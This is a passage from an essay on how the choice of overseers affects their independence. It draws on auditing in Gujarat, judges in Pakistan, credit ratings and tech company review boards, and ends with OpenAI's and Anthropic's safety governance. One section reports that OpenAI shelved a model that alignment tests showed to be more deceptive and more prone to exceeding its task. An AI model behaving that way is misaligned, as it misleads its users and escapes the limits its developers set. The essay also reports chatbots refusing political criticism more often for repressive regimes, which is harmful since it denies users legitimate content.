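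Some indirect evidence suggests which parts of the new rules mattered. Reported pollution under those rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy began to affect pay, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. But if the bonus caused it, a good part of the improvement came from paying for accuracy, which requires re-checks.

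Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second, so the same firm's reports can be compared under each. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. A stricter test, which also accounts for what the re-checks found, shows an effect in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant. Firms reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them, while still skewing their reports in favor of plants that had. The improvement therefore does not seem to have come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

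In Gujarat, changing the terms of the job changed what the same firms were willing to write. A reviewer's character may matter a great deal, but this finding weakens the case of any company that defends its choice of reviewer by citing the reviewer's reputation.

### What Gujarat adopted, and what others could copy

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not agree until 2015. Since March 2015, the Board's software has assigned auditors at random, so neither officials nor plants choose them, and the fee is fixed. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, the Board had not introduced on-site re-checks by outside experts, and its officials scrutinised the reports themselves. Gujarat had therefore adopted an untested version of the reform, without the re-checks needed to pay auditors for accuracy. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing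 auditors, may explain the omission.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and did not adopt it. India's national government has since gone further, at least on paper, by issuing the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment of auditors to projects and leave fees to later guidelines. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning whoever runs the project, among an auditor's tasks. How much choice this leaves to the people under audit will depend on the guidelines.

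AI companies could copy pooled payment more easily than random assignment. Pooled payment needs only a fund that the companies pay into and do not control. Random assignment needs a body with the authority to impose a reviewer, and enough competent reviewers to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment is also easier if reviewers can start work quickly. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor must invest heavily in learning a client's affairs, and that probably applies to anyone testing an advanced AI model.

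Re-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI safety reviews. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure its emissions with the same instruments. A second team can rerun safety tests on an AI model and catch invented or careless results, but no instrument measures how dangerous the model is, so two honest teams could agree on every test score and both be wrong about the risk.

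### Pakistan takes the choice away from its president

No evidence on courts is as clean as the Gujarat experiment, but a reform in Pakistan unintentionally created something close to an experiment. In April 2010, parliament amended the constitution to transfer the power to choose senior judges from the president to a judicial commission. Politicians gave up this influence partly because Pakistan's military rulers had used the courts to legalise their coups and jail opponents. A small committee drafted the change in secret, so judges and litigants had little chance to prepare for it.

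*The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (Mehmood, 2021) covers about 8,500 High Court cases from 1986 to 2019. Lawyers read each judgment and recorded whether the government had won. The government won about 50% of cases before the reform and 40% afterwards. The drop is weak evidence of the reform's effect by itself, because a lawyers' protest movement had disrupted the courts in 2007 and military rule had ended in 2008.

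To solve this, Mehmood used judges' birthdays. High Court judges in Pakistan had to retire at 62, and some benches had members who reached that age in 2010, just as the commission took over. Those benches got new judges from the commission straight away, while others kept the president's appointees for longer. The judges' birthdays were unrelated to the reform, so the two groups of benches should otherwise have been similar, and Mehmood found no sign that they had been diverging beforehand.

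For every 10% of a bench's judges who retired in 2010, the government's win rate afterwards was about 2 percentage points lower. A typical bench had seven judges, so one retirement cut the win rate by nearly 3 points. Retirements from 2007 to 2009, when the president still chose the replacements, had no such effect, so the arrival of new judges does not by itself explain the result.

The pattern across cases fits the idea that the president had been choosing friendly judges. The effect was largest when citizens accused the government of taking their land (3 points per 10% of judges) and smaller in human rights cases (2.3 points). It did not appear in criminal cases, where the state also takes part but a government seldom cares who wins. The commission's judges were about 35% less likely than the president's to have run for political office. Judges the president had appointed did not noticeably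 change their rulings when the new colleagues arrived, which suggests that the reform worked by changing who was picked. In Gujarat, by contrast, the same firms changed their behaviour.

Mehmood also looked at the quality of decisions, because a government that loses more often is not necessarily being treated more fairly. Cases on the affected benches ended about a month sooner for every 10% of judges appointed under the reform. Courts decided more cases on the evidence and fewer on technicalities, and the lawyers rated more outcomes as correct. These ratings are weaker evidence than the win rate, because judgments name the judges who wrote them and a lawyer who approved of the reform might have rated the new judges' work more favorably. Mehmood also estimated, in a rough calculation based on the main result, that the reform prevented land seizures worth 0.14% of GDP a year.

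The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Taken literally, it implies that replacing a whole bench would cut the government's win rate by about 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%. Only about 11.5% of judges reached retirement in 2010, so that figure extrapolates far beyond the turnover that year.

Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, re-ran Mehmood's data and code, found only minor errors and got the same main results. They took the lawyers' reading of the cases as given. An earlier legal commentary, Ijaz's *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan*, raises a more basic doubt. Ijaz argues that judges already clearly dominated appointments before 2010, and that the reform was an attempt to give parliament a role. If so, "presidential appointment" is a misleading name for the old system. But the benches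 with 2010 retirements still diverged from the others, so the new judges differed in some way, even if not quite in the way Mehmood's title implies.

The study is the best evidence available in favour of letting judges choose judges, but Pakistan's commission also included outsiders. The law minister, the attorney general and a lawyer nominated by the bar sat on it, and provincial members joined for High Court posts. Judges and former judges held a majority, which was enough to nominate. The commission was therefore much closer to the one an official review recommended for India in 2002 than to India's collegium, in which five judges meet alone. Mehmood's results support not letting a president choose judges, and they give no reason to think that a minority of outsiders does harm.

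### Jobs after retirement

A government that no longer chooses judges can still influence them by offering them posts when they retire. *Jobs for justice(s)* (Aney, Dam and Ko, 2021) tested whether the prospect of such posts affects rulings.

The study covers Supreme Court cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014. In the study, a judge's incentive to please the government depends on how important the case is and whether the judge retires early enough in the government's term to be rewarded. Suppose two judges hear equally important cases against the government, but one retires four years before the next election and the other four weeks before. Only the first can expect the current ministers to be in office long enough to offer a job. Judges have little control over this timing because they retire at a set age.

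Aney and colleagues find that this incentive influences decisions in the government's favour. They also find that judges who write favourable judgments are more likely to get prestigious posts afterwards, and they describe the pattern as corruption.

The link between judgments and jobs does not by itself prove that governments reward favourable rulings. A government might prefer to appoint retired judges who share its outlook, and such judges would have ruled for it anyway. The effect of timing is harder to explain this way, since a judge's honest opinions should not depend on the electoral calendar. But that result relies on the court allocating cases at random, as *Jobs for justice(s)* assumes. If a Chief Justice steered important cases towards judges who were about to retire and known to be sympathetic, the same pattern could appear even if no judge hoped for a job.

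The collegium had selected most of the judges in these cases. So if the finding holds, selection by peers did not stop the prospect of a government post from influencing them, and another remedy would be needed, such as a waiting period before a judge can accept one. The same concern arises when a company's trustee or outside reviewer later takes a job at the company. Random assignment would not remove it, since a randomly assigned auditor can still hope to work for the plant later.

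### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Company boards are closer to the arrangements at AI companies, but the evidence on them is weaker because nobody assigns directors at random. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts directors as co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office, on the assumption that the chief executive probably had a say in their appointment.

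The result can differ greatly from the usual count of independent directors. Suppose a board of ten has eight independent members, five of whom joined under the current chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual measure, but only 30% by the one Coles and colleagues prefer, which counts only independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office.

They find that as the co-opted share rises, a chief executive's job depends less on how well the company performs. Pay goes up without becoming more closely tied to results, and the company invests more. Their measure is also better than the usual one at predicting how well a board monitors. These results roughly fit Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model.

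The main difficulty is that the co-opted share of the board grows almost automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and those who stay longest tend to be those who have done well. A board that rarely threatens to dismiss such a chief executive may be lenient, or it may have seen ten years of good results. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem, but they cannot remove it as the random draw in Gujarat did.

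Later researchers disagree about whether co-option is harmful. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, connect it with defences against takeovers, higher executive pay and poor financial performance. *The bright side of co-opted boards* finds more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, apparently because managers who feel safe in their jobs can take on projects that might fail. *The effect of co-opted directors on firm risk during a stressful time* finds that companies with more co-opted directors had lower risk during the 2008 financial crisis. A review, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, describes two strands of work with opposite conclusions.

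The disagreement is more about whether these boards' behaviour is good for the company than about how they behave. The study of innovation also finds that managers' pay and dismissal respond less to performance when more independent directors are co-opted, but it treats this as useful protection for managers. Shareholders may well gain from a board that lets a chief executive take risks. People outside an AI company have less reason to welcome such a board, because they would bear much of the harm from an unsafe model but get little of the profit.

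### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid the two main American agencies for these ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't do so until 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). For those four years, Moody's was paid by the companies it rated, while S&P was still paid by the investors who relied on its ratings.

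The full study (Jiang and colleagues, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came only in bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This makes the finding more persuasive, because a general change in S&P's methods should have raised ratings for other bonds too.

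Still, this is one change at one company, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Testing whether the new ratings were inflated would require comparing them with how many of the bonds later defaulted. Besides changing the source of the money, the switch made each company that paid for a rating a customer the agency could lose.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the system in which issuers pay for their ratings. It accepts that this creates a potential conflict of interest but argues that the ratings are a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives would give. As evidence, it points out that even around the 2008 crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This shows that the agencies ranked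 the securities roughly correctly, but not that the ratings were at the right level, since raising every rating by two grades would leave the order unchanged.

*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) offers a better argument against simply changing who pays. It finds that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Capital rules make it expensive for some investors to hold low-rated bonds, so those who want the high yield benefit from a generous rating. The payers wanted leniency even though they were not the borrowers under review. The paper's logic is hard to fault, though it is a draft and covers only one agency.

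### Whom the selector needs protection from

The results from Gujarat and Pakistan are consistent because in both places the choice of overseer moved away from whoever stood to gain from a weak one. Factory owners in Gujarat wanted clean reports, and audits became more honest when the industry lost the power to choose its auditors. Pakistan's government wanted to keep the land it had taken, and judges became more willing to rule against it when their own profession gained the power to choose them. The judges, for the most part, had no stake in whether the land authority won.

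It is more useful to ask what a selector would gain from leniency than whether it is an insider or an outsider, as the investors who paid Egan-Jones show. The answer can also change from one task to another within the same institution. When a citizen sues the Indian government, the citizen needs protection from ministers, and the evidence from Pakistan supports keeping ministers from controlling who hears the case. When somebody complains about a judge, the complainant needs protection from the judiciary, and judges have something to gain from a lenient investigator. Mehmood counted how often the government won. He did not measure how the commission's judges treated complaints against colleagues, or whether the commission favoured judges' relatives, so his findings are no defence of the collegium on either charge.

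A company that picks the reviewer of its own AI model is in the same position as the Gujarat factory. It pays for the review and wants to pass, and others bear much of the harm if the model passes when it shouldn't. Letting a government choose the reviewer would help only to the extent that the government gains less than the company from a quick approval.

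## Earlier review boards appointed by technology companies

Members of the best-known review boards appointed by technology companies criticised the companies in public, sometimes harshly, but had little power to stop them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that reviewers chosen by a company will be lenient, but at these boards the lack of power was a bigger problem.

| Body | Who chose its members | What it could see | What it could block | How it ended or stands |
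|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | A co-founder of DeepMind | Nearly everything, by its own account | Nothing | Closed when the health team moved to Google |
| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Google | Never started work | Nothing | Google cancelled it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board, to June 2022 | Axon | The drone project, but not the plan for schools | Nothing | Nine of 13 members resigned |
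| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Meta and the first co-chairs, later mostly the board itself | What Meta agrees to provide | Meta's decisions on single posts | Still at work |

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health business in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, personally chose nine outsiders to review the business, none of whom had worked with him before. He wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". In their first annual report, the nine reviewers called the way he selected them ad hoc (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

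The other terms were generous. The reviewers took no pay, signed no secrecy agreements, set their own agenda and elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. When they spent £59,315, DeepMind agreed to a somewhat larger budget. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the head of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies to copy the arrangement. But the reviewers' only formal power was to publish their findings.

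Their first test concerned the records of 1.6 million patients, which the Royal Free hospital trust in London had passed to DeepMind. In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The reviewers published their own report the same week. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reports that they found the original agreement unclear but saw no evidence that anyone had breached it. The privacy group medConfidential complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers seemed happy with that. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reports that the reviewers, despite their special access, seemed unsure how the company applied AI to medical records.

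This is the best evidence of leniency in any of the four cases, but it is weak. The regulator also ruled against the hospital trust rather than DeepMind, agreeing with the reviewers' lawyer that DeepMind had only processed the data on the trust's behalf.

The second report, from June 2018, was tougher. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that the company had not explained how it meant to make money, and warned it against locking hospitals into its systems. The panel also asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if the company's managers left or if Alphabet, Google's parent company, overruled them, and advised DeepMind to find a way to make the promises hold in either case.

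DeepMind seemed to take its reviewers' 2018 report well. *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) thanked them for their "robust challenges". Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team was joining Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the review panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said the panel focused too much on Britain to suit an international business.

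That explanation is plausible, and there is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel because of its criticism. The reviewers had warned that a change of control could undo DeepMind's commitments. Their panel was one of the commitments undone, and they had no right to continue under the new owner.

The terms had also become slightly more favourable to the company before the reviews ended. In 2018 the reviewers accepted one-year appointments, usually renewable up to three years, and a fee of £6,157 a year, which they had proposed themselves. DeepMind's head of applied AI got the final say on new members. The reviewers also agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual report. The fee was probably too small to influence many people, but pay combined with renewable terms would matter more at a company that paid its reviewers well.

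### Google's council

Google's external advisory council on AI lasted nine days. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google had asked eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The council was to meet four times that year, according to Piper's (2019) *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

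One of the eight, professor Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March. Two days later, thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that the employees objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration. On 4 April, Google cancelled the whole council.

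Google's council never started work, so it is unknown whether its members would have been lenient, and questions of pay and access hardly arose. Its collapse does show a weakness of having a company choose the members alone. Nobody outside Google had agreed to the names or to a way of choosing them, so when people objected to one member, Google had no accepted procedure to point to. Joanna Bryson, a council member, thought political diversity made sense and did not believe Google wanted the council only for show, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. She may have been right about Google's motives, but the company still gave up on the idea within days.

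### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board, which advised it on its products, had 13 members from fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties, according to Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign*. For some years Axon took at least part of the board's advice. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* reports that Axon decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition in its body cameras, and that it respected the board's objection to a tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project is a centre at New York University whose director, Barry Friedman, was on the board.

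The board then spent more than a year examining a drone armed with a Taser and voted 8–4 against even a limited trial. A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway and place them in schools and other likely targets of mass shootings. The announcement followed shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Axon had also added live video surveillance, which was not in the plan the board studied.

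Before the announcement, members had pleaded with Axon to pull back, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Nine of them resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records that they had joined believing they could influence the company. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so unless the membership changed in the few weeks between the vote and the resignations, at least one person who resigned had not voted against it. That suggests the dispute was partly about how Axon had treated the board. Money does not seem to have been a factor.

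Axon halted the project as the nine left. One of them was a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF. EFF (2022) credited both public pressure and the resignations, and described the plan as thwarted "for now". The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones.

The members could therefore put effective pressure on the company by resigning together, but only once. It also worked when school shootings were in the news and journalists were paying attention. Resigning over an obscure software setting might have changed nothing, and the members would have lost what influence they had.

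### How Meta's board gets its members and money

Facebook (now Meta) announced in 2018 that it would set up a board to review its decisions about what people could post. The Oversight Board picked its first cases in October 2020. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who then chose the other founding members jointly with the company. Since then, a committee of the board has selected candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them. Like Anthropic's trust, the board was first selected by the company it oversees and now largely chooses its own new members.

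The company's first choices have had a lasting effect. Two of the four original co-chairs, Michael McConnell and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, were among the five people who signed the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already committed if it dislikes a ruling. In 2024, as the board made targeted budget cuts, Meta added $30 million, enough to keep it running through 2027. The trust does not guarantee any later payment, and Meta will decide on the next one knowing what the board has said about it.

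The Oversight Board also depends on Meta for information. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. The clearest example is cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra reviews and left some rule-breaking posts up for days. It took a whistleblower to reveal the programme. The board then investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it had cut the time to resolve most cross-check reviews by 96%.

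### How often the board overturns Meta

People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take their case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board decides which ones to hear. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024).

In 2024 the Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one were "summary" decisions, which its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changed its mind after the board had selected them. These made up 48% of the year's decisions, but the full share of cases in which Meta's original decision was reversed is higher, because the board also overturned Meta in some of the other 34, including one about a comment on Japan's prime minister. The five-year report does not give an overall rate.

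The rate at which the board overturns Meta's decisions doesn't prove whether it is independent, because the board picks its own cases. If Meta were wrong in only 1% of the appeals, there would still be about 5,600 mistakes, enough to fill the board's docket more than 80 times over. A board that chose only obvious mistakes could overturn Meta every time, even if Meta was usually right and the board was friendly towards it. A board that wanted to settle difficult questions would pick closer cases, so it might overturn Meta less often without being timid.

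Overturn rates are easier to interpret when the reviewer does not choose the cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified to settle disputes between social media users and platforms in the EU, processes the eligible disputes it receives. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 12,000 eligible disputes in the year to March 2026. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users decide which disputes to bring, so 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate, but the centre could not raise the figure by choosing cases where the platform was clearly wrong.

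The board's narrow remit is a further problem. When Meta loses a case, it usually has to restore or take down only one post. The board has no binding say over how Meta ranks posts, sells advertising or writes its rules. A company might be glad to lose such cases regularly, because each loss makes its overseer look strict and changes very little about how the company operates.

### How much of the board's advice Meta takes

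Disagreement can have greater consequences for Meta when the board recommends changes to the rules for everyone. Meta has to answer these recommendations within 60 days but can refuse them. The board's annual report gives their status as of August 2025.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
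| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The board's five-year report, from December 2025, says Meta has implemented 75% of the board's recommendations. The figures in the table come close to that only if unfinished work and unproven claims are counted. Published information confirmed that Meta had fully or partly implemented 34%. The board deserves credit for demanding proof and publishing the breakdown. But both the board and Meta have an interest in the board appearing effective, so neither has much reason to correct a flattering figure.

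Meta's own records also show a lot of unfinished work. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta lists 89 entries for the second half of that year: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 on which Meta planned no further updates.

Some of the changes were substantial. Meta began labelling AI-generated images and video after the board recommended it. Meta also relaxed its restrictions on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. Afterwards, the board's staff found that the number of daily posts containing the word rose 19.5% among posts with more than 50,000 views.

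### When Meta went around its board

In 2022 Meta asked the board for advice about Russia's war in Ukraine and then withdrew the request, citing danger to its employees. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* points out that Russia had been threatening platform employees long before Meta asked, but accepts that Meta had no good options. Still, if Meta can withdraw a question once it becomes dangerous, the board is least likely to advise on the hardest questions.

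Meta made its largest policy change in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said moderation had produced too much censorship. Meta dropped its ban on calling gay people mentally ill, among other rules, and stopped automatically scanning for less severe violations. The board objected in April, after Meta had made the changes. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board made 17 recommendations.

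Some critics wanted the members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign, as members of Axon's board had. Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes a spokesman for a rival campaign group, who called on them to resign en masse because Meta had "sidelined" them. The board continued its work, which is defensible because a mass resignation would have disrupted the only outside appeals body whose rulings Meta had promised to obey. But staying also lets Meta keep citing the board as proof of its accountability.

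The legal scholar Evelyn Douek also takes a mixed view of Meta's Oversight Board. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the board with meaningful independence and real reforms. But Douek's earlier paper, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, argues that the board has power over Meta only for as long as Meta permits.

The board's criticism of Meta has not noticeably softened since. In 2026 it began reviewing whole accounts as well as posts, and in June it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). In July it reported on political censorship in chatbots from Meta and four other companies. It found that the models refused requests for political criticism more than twice as often when the regime was repressive (MLex, 2026, *AI systems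 reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says*).

On 20 October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) publicly criticised Meta's handling of elections, again after the errors had occurred. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that Meta wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and advertising accounts linked to Brazil's President Lula. The co-chairs asked why cross-check, a programme the board had helped reform, had not covered the accounts.

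### Outspoken members with little power

Three of the four bodies did some work, and there is no good evidence that members of any of them became lenient. More often, members objected and the company went ahead anyway, as Axon did in 2022 and Meta in 2025. DeepMind's reviewers lost their role in a reorganisation. Members had the most influence when they asked little of the company, or when a public row made them harder to ignore.

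These four cases show that reviewers chosen by a company can be critical of it, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Two of the four also belonged to the same corporate group. All four are well known largely because of public disputes. A board that quietly approved everything would produce no resignations and few headlines, so outspoken boards are overrepresented among the famous ones. In 2018 DeepMind's reviewers knew of only one similar body elsewhere, the Guardian Council of the identity-checking company Yoti, which has attracted far less attention.

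The danger of leniency may also be greater than these four cases suggest. None of the four bodies could stop a product, so the companies risked little by appointing critics. In Gujarat, an honest audit could get a factory closed, so owners had a strong reason to hire auditors who would not report honestly. A company likewise has much more reason to want lenient members on a body with real power, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did in 2023.

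## The safety boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board. OpenAI has since given a committee the right to stop a model's release, and Anthropic has given a group of trustees the right to choose most of its board.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

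In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who sat on its board. Four of the six directors removed Altman, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board, and Altman regained his own seat the following March.

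These directors were independent in most formal senses. Altman could not remove them, and they had clear authority to dismiss him. But they could not make the staff accept his dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers. Many of those employees also had a financial stake in the company.

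The directors' access to information was weaker. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the chief executive decided how much to tell the directors who were supervising him.

A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused it. The board that commissioned the review had taken office in the deal that brought Altman back, so the review had a selection problem too. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The finding may still be right, in which case the crisis did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The directors who dismissed Altman had also explained very little in public. If they could have pointed to a failed safety test, more staff might have taken their side.

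Even so, the people being overseen outlasted their overseers without having any formal power over them. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive needs enough employees willing to carry out its decision.

### A veto for OpenAI's safety committee

Altman was an original member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so he helped to review his own company's safety. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that he would leave the committee, that Zico Kolter would chair it, and that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. This fixed the most obvious flaw, but OpenAI's board had created the committee and could weaken it again by a vote.

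That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the change, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's that lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require the company to change its safety procedures or halt a release. Kolter serves on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

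The committee can halt a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so it can act on risks that the tests do not measure. Without that provision, managers could answer any objection by pointing to a test score.

The memorandum's other advantage is that an outsider signed it, so California's attorney general would have grounds to object if OpenAI stripped the committee of its veto. But the attorney general would first have to find out, and the committee could leave its veto unused without breaking the agreement. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. But she thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

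The committee is less independent in how it gets its members. They come from the Foundation's board, and many of that board's directors also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. Aprill says of this overlap that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth, since its stake gains $26 billion for every $100 billion added to the company's value. The directors do not receive that money themselves, and it may pay for a lot of good work. But people who run a charity usually want it to have more to spend, and halting a major release could be expensive.

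Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, still makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's "final say" is a power to reverse that decision.

The right to object to a release is a weaker power than a requirement to approve it, because if the committee runs short of time, the model is released rather than delayed. OpenAI's committee also has to spot any problem in evidence that comes largely from staff who work for Altman.

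### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

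It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in this decision. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" by OpenAI, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also presents it as the company's choice. Kolter's committee may have pressed for it in private. Managers may have expected the committee to refuse, in which case its veto influenced them without being used. Or they may have decided before the committee saw the results. OpenAI could settle this by publishing whether the committee reviewed the model and how its members voted, which would reveal nothing sensitive about the model.

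Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit and notes that it had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns. But he argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

The credit seems deserved, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Its decision also counts against the assumption that a company always wants its models to pass. The factories in Gujarat lost nothing when their waste water poisoned somebody else's fields, whereas OpenAI's customers would have been the first to suffer from a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. A better test of the committee would come if managers wanted to release a model that pleased customers but endangered other people, and the committee objected.

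### Who picks Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to address the same gap between customers and everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that a company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the costs it imposes on them, while the general public cannot. In Anthropic's view, corporate law makes this worse because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the public interest ahead of profit, but that status alone gives them little reason to do so.

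The company therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, which has no financial value but lets its holder, the Trust, elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors the Trust elects was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the arrangement, describes it as Anthropic's main innovation.

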